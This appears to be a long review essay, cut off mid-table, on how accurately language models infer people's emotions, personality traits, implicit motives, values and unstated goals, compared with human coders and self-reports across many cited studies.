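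People also have trouble judging how supported someone felt from reading their conversation. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared outsiders' ratings with support seekers' own reports of how understood, accepted or cared for they felt. The median weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for trained experts. The experts may have judged how skilfully someone offered support rather than whether the seeker felt supported.

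### Emotions in posts and customer chats

Studies of emotion give indirect evidence about needs, but they usefully compare models with human readers. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 authors, who labelled the emotions in their own posts from a list of 27 plus "neutral". For each post, the researchers recruited three readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three who differed on at least two of these. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled every post. Developers have since released much more capable models.

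Like the study of consumers' emotions, this one reports F1. It combines precision (the share of a reader's labels that match the author's) with recall (the share of the author's labels that the reader finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose authors label 20 posts as joyful, and a reader labels 25, including 10 of the authors' 20. The precision is 10/25, or 0.40, the recall is 10/20, or 0.50, and F1 is 0.44. Labelling every post joyful would lower precision, and labelling only the most obvious one would lower recall, so a reader can't get a high F1 either way.

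| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People with a similar background to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People with a different background | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Each figure is an average over the emotions, so the models' F1 is 0.40 rather than the 0.43 that comes from applying the F1 formula to their average precision and recall.

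The models did better than both groups of people because they found more of the authors' emotions. Their labels were no more likely to be right than those of readers with a similar background. The voting rule may have contributed to their lead, because a label counted only if most of the group chose it, and the models generally agreed with one another more than the people did. If three human readers each noticed a different emotion that the author had felt, the group got no credit for any of them.

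Adding the post author's age, gender and race to the prompt hardly improved the models' inferences. Li, Zhou and colleagues found a statistically significant change in F1, but the median F1 per post stayed at 0.4.

Posts with words such as "happy" or "thank you" were easy for everyone. A harder one introduced a pet dove by name, with a smiley, and its author had chosen love, excitement and optimism. Other authors chose "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional. The authors were labelling posts up to a year old, and the instructions asked which emotions each post expressed, so their answers may differ from what they felt as they wrote.

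Customer service chats are closer to the charger comment. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) had 179 people play customers in written chats with an apparent chatbot. A hidden person wrote the replies and tried to steer the customer's mood. The participants later labelled the emotions in their first conversation, and three outside annotators labelled 838 messages from one conversation per participant.

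The annotators agreed with each other fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha between an annotator and the participants averaged only 0.21.

More than 70% of the labels for relief, fear and admiration came only from the participants, while 91% of the labels for desire came only from the annotators. Perhaps a customer who writes "I want a refund" is stating a do-goal and doesn't think of it as an emotion. The annotators were human and the customers were acting, so the study is evidence about how far text reveals feelings in general, but it doesn't directly measure how well language models infer them.

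The tone of a text can also change without a clear change in how its writer feels. In a small trial of a chatbot for practising mindfulness, *GenAI-DBT* (2026) found that participants' writing became more positive than that of people using a general chatbot, but the two groups' ratings of their own mood did not differ significantly.

Current feelings are much easier to infer when people set out to describe them. In *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (2025), people answered open-ended questions about their inner state, and a language model predicted their scores on a depression questionnaire. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.56 to 0.78 on individual questions. The model's predictions were too high for people with no symptoms and too low for those with severe symptoms, so they again spanned too narrow a range, though the model still told people apart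 well. The researchers think these correlations are probably close to the upper limit for text that is less directly about a person's state.

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) found something similar with a companion program that people talked to about their day. The program's estimates correlated strongly with how pleasant people said they felt, moderately with how much in control they said they felt, and only weakly with how calm or worked up they said they were (arousal). A sentence like "I'm annoyed about the train" shows that the feeling is unpleasant but not how strong it is.

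### Why some traits are easier to read

Personality traits are also only indirect evidence about needs, but researchers have compared inferred traits with self-reports much more often. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to 200 Facebook updates from each of 1,000 people. The models' scores correlated with the people's own questionnaire scores at an average of 0.29 across the Big Five traits. For 68 of these people, Facebook friends had filled in a short questionnaire about them, and the friends' ratings correlated with the self-reports at about 0.30. By this measure the models did about as well as friends, although the sample with friends' ratings was small.

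In the same study, the models' scores on several traits were further from the self-reports for men than for women, but the correlations within each gender were not significantly different. The models placed men less accurately on the scale but ranked them about as well as they ranked women.

A model can learn much more about a person when it tries to draw them out. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 people chat with versions of GPT-4. When the chatbot was told to bring out the user's personality without revealing this aim, the average correlation between inferred and self-reported personality was 0.44. It was 0.22 when the chatbot was only getting to know the user, and 0.12 when it was an ordinary assistant. The last figure is probably the most relevant to companies that hope to learn about customers from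 everyday requests.

More personal text seems to help as well. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial models on people's streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores matched self-reports about as well as, or better than, established benchmarks such as ratings by others, and the average of all seven matched best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health, so they captured more than how people tend to answer questionnaires.

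Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) reported in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* that GPT-5 mini, with prompts alone, inferred personality poorly and inconsistently from 518 interviews. They then fine-tuned an older model, GPT-4.1 mini, on transcripts paired with the speakers' own personality scores. On interviews held back for testing, the better of two runs produced estimates that correlated with those scores at 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness.

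Those are high figures for personality, but they may overstate how well the model inferred individual traits. The interviews came from five groups, including firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and first-year students, and each group answered different questions. If firefighters rated themselves as more conscientious than students did, the model could score well just by recognising which interviews came from firefighters. Checking the correlation within each group would show how well the model distinguished between people in the same group.

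*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) comes closer to having the baseline that the charger study lacked. Models read a person's social media posts and then answered a personality questionnaire as that person. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions, and adding more of them didn't systematically reduce the error. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 inferred traits with correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40. The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, so a company can't simply keep the inferences that a model is sure about.

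A stable trait should be easier to infer than a current need, because a sociable person leaves small clues in many posts, and combining the posts partly cancels out the errors from each one. Suppose an estimate from one post correlates at only 0.1 with the person's extraversion. If the errors in different posts were independent, the average of 20 estimates would correlate at 0.41 and the average of 200 at 0.82. Averaging can't help in the same way with a need that matters during one trip, since it may appear in only a single comment.

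In practice, averaging helps much less than this. Peters and Matz found that most correlations were close to their maximum, only about 0.3, well before 200 updates. Much of the error must therefore be the same from post to post, as when someone who is miserable at home looks cheerful in all 200 Facebook updates.

Stable traits aren't always easier to infer, either. The questionnaire on comparing oneself with others measures a fairly lasting tendency, but its correlation in the study of adolescents was −0.14, while the measure of communication about mental health covered only the past month and had a correlation of 0.38. It seems to matter more whether the trait or behavior appears in the text. Talkative people talk a lot and angry customers often complain, but people can compare themselves with their friends without writing about it.

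The charger owner's wish to feel safe is hard to infer on both counts, because the only evidence is one short comment that doesn't mention it. It may still be easier to guess than an adolescent's sense of belonging, since people buy chargers for a limited number of reasons. None of these studies tests that directly.

Researchers need repeated reports from the same people to properly separate stable traits from passing states. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) describes one such dataset, in which American service workers wrote short essays over several years and rated their own feelings each time. A similar dataset of self-rated needs would show whether a model detects changes in a person's needs or only learns what that person is usually like.

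### How far to trust these comparisons

All the adolescents in the study of private messages had a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and 67 of the 80 were female at birth. Depression may make people feel alone among friends who are trying to help, which would widen the gap between the messages and the questionnaires. The models might predict belonging better in a group where people with more affectionate friends usually feel closer to others.

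The models also had no information about parts of the adolescents' lives, such as what happened at school or on other apps. About 14% of the messages in the archives were photos, calls, reactions or other non-text items, and the models' input showed only that these existed. Eight of the ten models date from 2025, and the largest has 120 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

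Ding and colleagues argue that a better model would not solve the basic problem, because no amount of skill can recover a feeling that the messages don't contain. This is true if the messages contain no trace of the feeling, but a perceptive reader might notice that an adolescent always starts the conversation or jokes about being forgotten, and the weaker models may have missed such clues. The study can't determine whether the clues were absent or the models missed them. One test would be to compare the models by size. The argument would be stronger if the largest model did no better on belonging than one with 8 billion parameters, but much better on discrimination.

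Self-reports also contain errors, because people forget things, interpret the same question differently, and can misjudge themselves. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people's ratings of their own empathy had no relationship with the scores language models gave them for how well they expressed empathy in conversation.

Random errors in a questionnaire limit how high a correlation can go, but they can't explain the result for belonging. If the belonging score has a reliability of 0.7, even a perfect reading of adolescents' true feelings would correlate with it at √0.7, or about 0.84. Errors of this size would reduce a true correlation of 0.40 to about 0.33, which is still well above the observed 0.05.

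Systematic errors are harder to rule out, and how much they matter depends on the question. If an adolescent reports receiving no helpful messages and the archive contains twenty, the archive may be the better record of what happened, but it doesn't disprove a report of feeling alone. Ding and colleagues suggest that a system could point out the supportive exchanges and ask how the person experienced them. The answer could show whether the adolescent had forgotten the exchanges when filling out the questionnaire or the model had misclassified politeness as support.

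## Do models read needs and motives as trained readers do?

Psychologists usually measure implicit motives, the needs people may not know they have, by having trained readers score stories people write. Language models trained for this task now agree with trained readers about as well as the readers agree with each other. General-purpose models have done less well on tests of motives and values, but several of those tests were written partly with other models, and trained readers often disagree about the answers.

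### Scoring picture stories

In the Picture Story Exercise, people look at four to eight pictures of social situations, such as a couple by a river, and spend five minutes writing an imaginative story about each one. Trained readers, or coders, then mark every sign of a motive. Coding one person's stories takes 20 to 30 minutes, according to *Are implicit motives revealed in mere words?*. Before they start, coders usually have to reach more than 85% agreement with experts on practice stories.

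Researchers mostly score three motives, the needs for achievement, affiliation and power. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) defines them as capacities to enjoy mastering challenging tasks (achievement), close, friendly relationships (affiliation), and having an impact on others (power).

A widely used manual by the psychologist David Winter lists what counts as a sign of each motive. As *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome* summarises it, coders mark power when a character controls or impresses others, gives unsolicited advice or provokes a strong emotion. They mark affiliation when a character shows warm feelings, is sad about a separation, spends time with friends or looks after someone. For example, a coder would mark power if a ship's captain orders a passenger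 back to her cabin, and affiliation if the passenger sits there missing her daughter. A person's score for a motive is the total number of marks across all their stories, usually adjusted for length.

In *Automatic Implicit Motive Codings Are at Least as Accurate as Humans’*, Nilsson, Runge and colleagues (2025) trained models on 85,028 sentences that human coders had scored. They used RoBERTa, a language model much smaller and older than the ones behind today's chatbots. The models estimate the probability that each sentence expresses a motive, and the researchers add up these probabilities for each person.

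The table shows intraclass correlations for 551 people whose stories the models hadn't seen, and averages for human coders in earlier studies, from the *Supplemental Material for Automatic Implicit Motives Codings are at Least as Accurate*. The single-sentence figures are for a version of the models that did slightly better at the person level.

| Motive | Coders with each other | Models with coders, whole person | Models with coders, single sentences |
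|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Power | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Affiliation | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

The models agree with coders much more closely on a person's total score than on single sentences. Each person wrote about 38 sentences, so many of the errors cancel out in the total.

The pictures could explain part of the agreement, but not most of it. The stories came from 16 studies that used different sets of pictures. In an earlier version of the models, the correlation for achievement was 0.86 for stories about a picture of applause but only 0.19 for stories about the couple by the river, probably because hardly anyone wrote about achievement when they saw a couple. A model could therefore look accurate just by detecting which pictures people had seen. But the correlations within single studies, where this would help less, still averaged 0.80 for achievement,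 0.77 for power and 0.85 for affiliation.

### Who was right when models and coders disagreed?

Nilsson and colleagues also gave three new coders sentences on which the models and the original coders strongly disagreed. The new coders sided with the models in 85% of cases. This is good evidence that many of the models' apparent mistakes were slips by the original coders, who had to read thousands of sentences.

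This result doesn't show that the models make fewer mistakes overall. A strong disagreement presumably requires a confident model, so the test leaves out sentences on which the models were unsure. Suppose the coders make 50 mistakes, all on sentences that the models confidently get right, while the models make 9 confident mistakes and 80 hesitant ones. New coders would side with the models in 50 of the 59 strong disagreements, or 85%, even though the models made 89 mistakes and the coders 50.

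Some disputes have no clear answer. In one story, two American presidential candidates fight a "duel". One of the new coders marked this as power, another marked it as both power and achievement, and the power model gave power a probability of only 5%. An election is both a contest to win and a way to get power over others, so each reading is defensible.

Automated systems for coding motives don't always agree. *Comparing automated Implicit Motive models* (Ring, 2026) tested three of them on 1,358 sentences from Winter's training manual: Nilsson and colleagues' set of models, the Automated Motive Coder, and a model that Ring had helped to develop. *Automatically Coding Implicit Motives in Picture Story Exercises*, by the Automated Motive Coder's developers, describes that system as about as accurate as expert coders. The model Ring had helped to develop did best, with F1 scores of 0.80 to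 0.87 for the three motives, compared with 0.62 to 0.75 for the other two systems.

F1 is a better measure here than the share of correct decisions. Checking each of 1,358 sentences for three motives takes 4,074 decisions, and the right answer is "no" in 3,601 of them. A reader who found no motives would therefore be right 88% of the time.

One of the manual's sentences describes someone laughing about the time a companion pushed them through the ice while skating. The manual scores it for both power and affiliation. Ring's model detected both, the Automated Motive Coder detected only power, and Nilsson and colleagues' models narrowly missed both. Even Ring's model, trained on more than 350,000 sentences, has trouble with idioms, metaphors and indirect wording. *Motivational Computing* (Ring, 2026) advises researchers to keep checking the model's scores by hand.

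### From the story to the writer

Even if a model scores a story for power exactly as an expert would, a high score shows only that power features heavily in the story. We need further evidence to show that the writer wants power.

In the study by Nilsson and colleagues, the best evidence for the models that doesn't rely on a coder's opinion comes from two classic experiments. Researchers had aroused a motive in some of the participants before they wrote their stories, and the models reproduced the original results from the text. This shows only that the models can detect differences between groups, and they could still be wrong about many individuals.

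Motives scored from stories agree much less with what people say about themselves. Köllner and Schultheiss combined studies of 6,151 people and found a correlation of only 0.13 between story-based and self-reported motives, and 0.04 for the power motive. *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* (Rawolle, Schultheiss and Schultheiss, 2013) found no significant positive correlation between the motives in people's stories and their personal goals.

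Köllner and Schultheiss take the low correlation as support for the view that people have two separate systems of motivation, one of which they can't observe in themselves. The correlation could instead be low because the stories measure motives poorly. More accurate automatic scoring can't settle this, because scores from a model that matched the coders perfectly would correlate just as weakly with self-reports. Either way, picture-story scores would be almost useless for learning a customer's goals.

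The method would also be hard to use on short comments. In *Implicit motives predict affective responses to emotional expressions*, participants wrote an average of 919 words, which contained 4.7 signs of power and 5.6 of affiliation. At those rates, 50-word comments about a portable charger would average about 0.3 of each, so most would score zero. Even scores from full sets of stories aren't very stable. The article cites a correlation of 0.71 between scores taken a day apart and 0.25 between scores taken ten years apart.

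### Customer needs in reviews

Market research firms train analysts to turn what customers write into statements of what those customers need. For example, when a customer complained that a new toothbrush had no 30-second timer, an analyst wrote that the customer wanted to know how long to spend on each step of brushing. "Need" here means a benefit that a product could provide, so it is usually closer to a do-goal than to a psychological need.

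Timoshenko, Mao and Hauser (2026), in *Transforming the Voice of the Customer*, tested whether models could identify customers' needs from what they say. Their ordinary model was Vicuna 13B, an openly available model from 2023. They fine-tuned a second version on examples from a market research firm's 1,549 pairs of customer quotations and the needs its analysts had drawn from them. The examples covered ten kinds of product but not wood stain, the product used in the main test.

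Three professional evaluators read 150 sentences from reviews and forums about wood stain. Each sentence came with a statement from an analyst and one from each model, in random order and without any sign of who had written it. The evaluators accepted about 80% of the analysts' statements as proper customer needs. The paper reports effect sizes rather than percentages for the differences, but these imply the following rough figures:

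| Question for the evaluators | Analysts | Specially trained model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a customer need? | 80% | 90% | 24% |
| Does it have enough detail? | 80% | 78% | 59% |

The ordinary model scored only 24% mostly because it summarised the review or suggested a solution instead of stating a need in the form the profession expects. From one review, the analysts concluded that the customer wanted to see which areas they had already covered with stain. The ordinary model wrote "Easy to see coverage", which is on the right topic but less useful to a product developer. The low score doesn't mean that the model misunderstood the reviews. The evaluators also judged whether each statement followed from the review. For the 90 sentences that had originally led analysts to a need, they accepted 91% of the analysts' statements, about as many of the ordinary model's, and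 slightly more of the specially trained model's.

Further tests suggest that fine-tuning mainly taught the model how to rewrite text in the right form. About 600 examples were enough, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters did roughly as well as one with 14 billion. In these comparisons, an automatic classifier trained on the evaluators' ratings judged the outputs instead of the evaluators. The fine-tuned model would also rewrite almost anything as a customer need. It returned "a better rest" when given the closing line of *A Tale of Two Cities*, in which a man goes to his death.

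The results provide little evidence about today's best general models. Timoshenko and colleagues found informally that GPT-4o's statements resembled Vicuna's, but the professional evaluators didn't rate GPT-4o's. Detailed instructions with ten examples also made an ordinary model much better, though not as good as the specially trained one.

A more serious limitation is that the evaluators worked for the firm that had supplied the training examples and employed the analysts. They didn't know who had written each statement, but they knew the firm's style, which the specially trained model had learned to copy. Nobody asked the customers whether the statements described what they wanted. The study therefore shows that a model can do this job to the firm's satisfaction, which is commercially valuable, but not that the firm understands its customers.

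The specially trained model's lead was even larger in a second test, on toothbrushes and toothpaste. But the analysts were at a disadvantage, because they had matched review sentences to a list of 86 existing needs instead of writing a new statement for each sentence.

The model's clearest advantage was how much it could read. It read all 14,341 sentences about wood stain, while the analysts read 1,000 that software had picked out. When other analysts sorted the combined results into 30 groups of needs, the model had found at least one need in every group, and the original analysts had found at least one in 24 of them. Analysts miss many needs even when they read everything. In a 1993 study that Timoshenko and colleagues cite, individual analysts found an average of 54% of the needs eventually identified.

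Psychological needs sometimes appear in this kind of research. In interviews for an association of product developers, newcomers felt like outsiders because long-standing members knew each other and talked in acronyms. The newcomers' do-goal might be to understand the conversation, but the need behind it is clearly to belong.

### Choosing a motive from a list

*MOTIVEBENCH* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions, which are easier to score than written statements. It has 200 scenarios about people with detailed profiles, each with three questions: why the person acted as they did, what a person with a given motive would do, and what both the motive and the action are. Some scenarios are based on Amazon reviews. A shopper might buy a phone to keep in touch with family, which the researchers class as a social need, or choose one with a long battery life for travelling,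 which they class as a safety need.

GPT-4o scored 80.89%, the best result among 29 models, compared with about 17% for guessing. It got 92% on scenarios from Amazon but only about 77% on those from blogs and invented profiles. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models would probably do better. Models had particular trouble with love and belonging among Maslow's levels. They also tended to choose motives that were too rational or too noble. If someone drives two hours to return a book to a friend, a model might answer that the person values honesty, when most people would guess that the person wanted to see the friend.

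Asking the models to reason step by step made most of them worse, and GPT-4o's score fell to 76.33%. Yong and colleagues suggest that people choose the answer that suits the situation, while reasoning at length leads a model to choose the most logical one. Zhu and colleagues' step-by-step prompts didn't help with product comments either.

Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 drafted this test's questions and answers and criticised each other's drafts, and the researchers then revised every question by hand. Each question went to five human annotators, who agreed with 93% of the intended answers. The researchers then corrected the disputed questions, so the 93% measures agreement with the draft answers, not human performance on the finished test. The researchers also chose the final questions to balance ones that strong models found easy with ones they found hard. GPT-4o's 81% score therefore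 depends partly on that mix and doesn't mean that it understands 81% of people's motives.

*MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models revise their guesses about characters' motives as a story develops. It has 1,000 stories told in pictures and text, with 16,092 questions about why characters do things. In one story, a woman named Debbie sits alone at a formal dinner and reaches for her phone. At this point, the correct answer is that she is curious and wants new information. Two pictures later, the phone shows a family photo, and the correct answer becomes that she wants to feel close to her family.

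A question can have several correct answers, so Chung and colleagues report both exact matches and F1. If the answer key lists only belonging and a model picks belonging and safety, the response is not an exact match, but its F1 is 0.67.

| Model | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-multimodal | 39.2% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.7% | 53.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31.9% | 55.0% |
| o4-mini | 26.6% | 53.1% |

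Models often found a correct motive but not the exact set of motives. When Gemini 3 Flash got the text without the pictures, its exact matches fell from 35.7% to 13.6%, while its F1 score, which gives partial credit, fell only from 53.7% to 49.2%. It probably picked extra motives when it had less information.

Several models found the actions in the pictures and drafted the possible answers, but people decided which answers were correct. Three computer science students, trained by a researcher with a background in psychology, labelled the motives and agreed well (Fleiss's kappa of 0.75 to 0.81). Even so, the drafted options can limit the test, as Debbie's story shows. Just before she reaches for the phone, her companion has been looking at his own phone, leaving her in silence. A perceptive reader might already guess that she is lonely, but none of the four options at that point mentions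 company, so the reader would have to choose curiosity or be marked wrong.

### The values that models confuse

One study shows in unusual detail how models misidentify values, though this is only indirect evidence about needs, which are narrower. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 short Russian texts and asked which of ten values each one expressed. The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged them in a circle with compatible values next to each other. For example, benevolence (caring about people close to oneself) is next to universalism (caring about everyone and nature).

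The 20 models in the main analysis chose the expected value 68.3% of the time and included it in their top three 89.2% of the time. About half of their errors were neighbouring values, twice as many as the researchers would expect from the models' general preferences for certain labels. Most of these confusions ran mainly in one direction:

| Expected value | Models' answer | How often | Reverse error |
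|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

One-way errors matter most when counting values across many texts. If 100 texts express universalism and 100 express benevolence, these error rates alone would give totals of about 73 and 127. A campaign for equal access to medicine, which expresses universalism, would be counted as charity, a form of benevolence. The stimulation and hedonism errors largely cancel out in the totals, although the individual texts are still mislabeled. Models also tended to mistake security for power, so they might read a parent's worry about a child as a wish to control them.

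The answer key again came mostly from models. ValueLlama, a model built to label values, and GPT-4.1-mini each labelled 43,165 texts. The researchers kept the 14,516 on which the two agreed and chose 100 of the highest-scoring texts for each value. These texts were probably easier for other models to label than ordinary writing would be. Two people then labelled every text independently. At least one agreed with the key on 95% of texts, but both agreed with it on only 61%.

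Individual annotators matched the key 78.1% of the time, while the best model, Google's Gemma 4 26B, matched it 85.9%. Gemma may simply be better at predicting what other models would answer, so its higher score doesn't show that it understands values better than people do.

### Scoring autonomy, competence and relatedness

Researchers have also used a model to score the three needs of self-determination theory directly, in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen to personality-verified synthetic* (2026). Four chatbots advised simulated people. GPT-5.4 then read each full conversation and rated, from 1 to 7, how far the chatbot had supported or frustrated the person's autonomy, competence and relatedness. DeepSeek-V3.2 got the highest ratings for supporting autonomy and relatedness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for supporting competence.

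Language models played the people in these conversations, so nobody's needs were met or frustrated. The ratings may still be useful for comparing how chatbots behave, because "You should leave him" supports autonomy less than "What would you like to happen?" no matter who is listening. But people can feel controlled by a polite question and supported by blunt advice, and only a study that also asked people how they felt could show whether GPT-5.4's ratings match their experience.

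### When trained readers disagree

We shouldn't expect a model to agree with a trained reader much more often than another good reader would. Chetvergov and colleagues' two human annotators chose the same value for only 62.4% of texts. Suppose each text has one right answer, and each annotator finds it 79% of the time and otherwise makes a random mistake. They would then agree on about 62% of texts (0.79 × 0.79), and a perfect model would match either annotator on only 79%.

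Some texts support several readings, so the disagreement this calculation attributes to readers may partly come from the texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* looked for signs of this in tasks from 14 political science studies. Three doctoral students and 13 models labelled 100 texts from each study using the same written rules. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. When the students disagreed about a text, the models were also more likely to disagree with them and with one another. Clearer rules increased agreement among people and between people and models, so some of the earlier disagreement came from the instructions.

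The same is likely true of needs. For example, a rule that the charger owner's peace of mind counts as security would make readers agree more without helping them understand the owner better, because it would only settle which label to use.

Agreement scores can also make good labeling look bad. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five models label 2,560 messages from teachers to an AI system, using a set of 72 labels. Some labels required the reader to infer what a teacher was trying to achieve. They scored agreement between two readers by dividing the number of labels both chose by the number of different labels chosen by either. If one reader chooses "feedback" and "grading" and another chooses "feedback" and "lesson planning", the score is 1/3.

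Agreement among the people was 0.52, while their agreement with the models averaged 0.30. By the usual standard, the models did much worse. Liu and colleagues then showed pairs of label sets to an education researcher who didn't know where they came from. When the researcher had a preference, it was for the human labels 51.5% of the time and the model labels 48.5% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. A ranking based on all the comparisons put two of the models above two of the three people.

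The trained readers may have agreed with each other partly because they had trained together. They did three rounds of practice and discussed borderline cases, so they shared habits that weren't all in the written instructions. For several labels, the expert rejected the readers' agreed answer and preferred the models'. For some others, readers and models agreed moderately well, but the expert thought neither had done a good job.

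Only one expert made this judgment, and that expert could have biases too. The labels were also about teaching, but the method would work equally well for needs. Researchers could show experienced designers two anonymous readings of the charger comment, one by a colleague and one by a model, and ask which they would rather use. They should also let the designers reject both, as Liu and colleagues did, because a forced choice wouldn't show whether either reading was good.

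Preferences still depend on a reader's judgment, but an experiment modelled on the motive-arousal studies wouldn't. Researchers could remind half of a group of travellers of a time they were stranded, then ask everyone to write about a portable charger without mentioning the reminder. If the model can read security needs, it should find more of them in the comments from people who got the reminder. The result would show only that the model can tell the two groups apart, but nobody would have to decide in advance what any single comment means.

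## Can an assistant find a goal the user has left out, and should it guess or ask?

A researcher reading reviews or diaries has only the text, but an assistant such as ChatGPT can ask people what they want. It can also guess, or answer only what they asked. The best choice depends partly on how accurate its guesses are. Accuracy is easier to measure when researchers hide the goal themselves, because they then know the right answer without relying on self-reports or judgment.

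### Predicting an opponent

The false-belief story about the ball in the basket is one test with a known answer. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) cites a 2023 report by Tomer Ullman that small changes to such stories made models fail. For example, if the ball is moved to a glass box, the character will see it on returning and look there. A model that still answers "the basket" is probably repeating the usual ending.

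Ullman tested models that are now long out of date. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, cite work in which models often matched or beat people on the standard stories but struggled with tasks that needed more complex reasoning and planning. Because a model may be able to solve a story with shortcuts, Sohail and colleagues instead used games in which the model has to deal with an opponent who reacts to its moves.

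In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. The employee wants to be working when the employer inspects and shirking when it doesn't, so predicting the employer's next move helps. Sohail and colleagues had 67 people and four models play the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that learned from the player's choices and accounted for what the player would expect it to do. Some models also played a version in which they had to predict the employer's move before choosing their own.

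| Player | Average points per round | With a prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |
| People | About 27 | Not tested |

GPT-5 did about as well as people, and so did GPT-4.1 when it made predictions first. Making predictions helped all three models that tried it, including Gemini, which earned over 50% more points with predictions than without, even though its predictions were significantly less accurate than a coin toss.

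Gemini may have done better because it became harder to predict. Without the prediction step, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, and an employer that can learn will soon inspect a player who always shirks. When the models made predictions, they switched between working and shirking more often, and the groups that switched more generally earned more. A player can therefore improve a lot without understanding the employer any better.

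GPT-5 clearly outscored people in a version of rock-paper-scissors played against programs of three levels of sophistication. It was the only player whose score rose as the programs became more sophisticated. But the conditions favoured the models, which were given a written record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit. People had three seconds for each move and had to rely on memory.

Xie and colleagues measured how well models understood their opponents separately from how well they played. In their game of hide-and-seek, the hider picks one of two options, and the seeker wins by picking the same one. Suppose the hider goes left with probability 0.95. A seeker who estimates 0.55 will look left, and so will one who estimates 0.95, so the score can't distinguish a poor estimate from a perfect one. Because the opponents were programs, the researchers could look up the true probabilities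 and compare them with the model's estimates.

GPT-5.4 could use information about its opponent very well but had trouble working it out from the opponent's moves. When it used its own estimate of what the opponent expected it to do, it chose the better option in 66.7% of 54 decisions. When the researchers gave it the opponent's actual expectation, this rose to 96.3%. In another test, its estimates of these expectations had more than twice the squared error of a constant guess of 50%. The tests were small, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

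These games are also only indirect evidence about latent goals, because everyone knows that the opponent wants to win. A closer test would involve players who want different things. *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) combines the inspection game with a social prediction game to study whether models can learn players' motives, such as greed or a dislike of risk, and use them to predict what the players do. Brown University's *Study reveals how humans learn hidden motives to achieve accurate social prediction* describes a game of this type in which the payoffs change from round to round, which helps separate motives from habits. A model that has inferred that a player is greedy should be able to predict that player's choice under new payoffs, while a model that only predicts that people will repeat their last move will often be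 wrong.

### Goals missing from the instructions

An assistant can do exactly what someone asked and still not do what they wanted. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) illustrates this with a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule the payment for the end of the month and use a credit card, but the chatbot immediately takes the money from a current account, which leads to overdraft fees. The do-goal was clear, but the customer had left out conditions that seemed too obvious to mention.

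To test whether models can find such omissions, Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 planning problems in five domains: stacking blocks (Blocksworld), preparing snacks for children (Childsnack), delivering packages (Driverlog), exploring with planetary rovers (Rovers) and taking pictures from satellites (Satellite). In each problem, an imaginary person had two to six goals, and the researchers removed at least one from the robot's copy. The person also had false beliefs about the starting situation, which made the task look easier than it was. The researchers gave the models the remaining goals, the real starting situation, the one the person believed in and the person's plan, and asked them to list all of the person's goals.

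The person's plan is useful evidence of their goals, but it can be hard to interpret. Suppose the robot knows only that block 5 should go on block 1, and the person's plan also puts block 3 on block 4. The second placement could be another goal or a step toward one. The model has to separate the person's motor-goals from their do-goals, just as a designer does when interpreting a product comment.

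The researchers then had the models ask questions about the person's goals, gave them the answers and set the same task again. The table shows results before and after the questions for the two models that completed most of the problems, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B. A problem counts as solved only if the model listed every goal and added no others.

| Domain | Gemma, hidden goals found | Gemma, problems solved | Qwen, hidden goals found | Qwen, problems solved |
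|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 33% → 66% | 13% → 42% | 44% → 47% | 19% → 27% |
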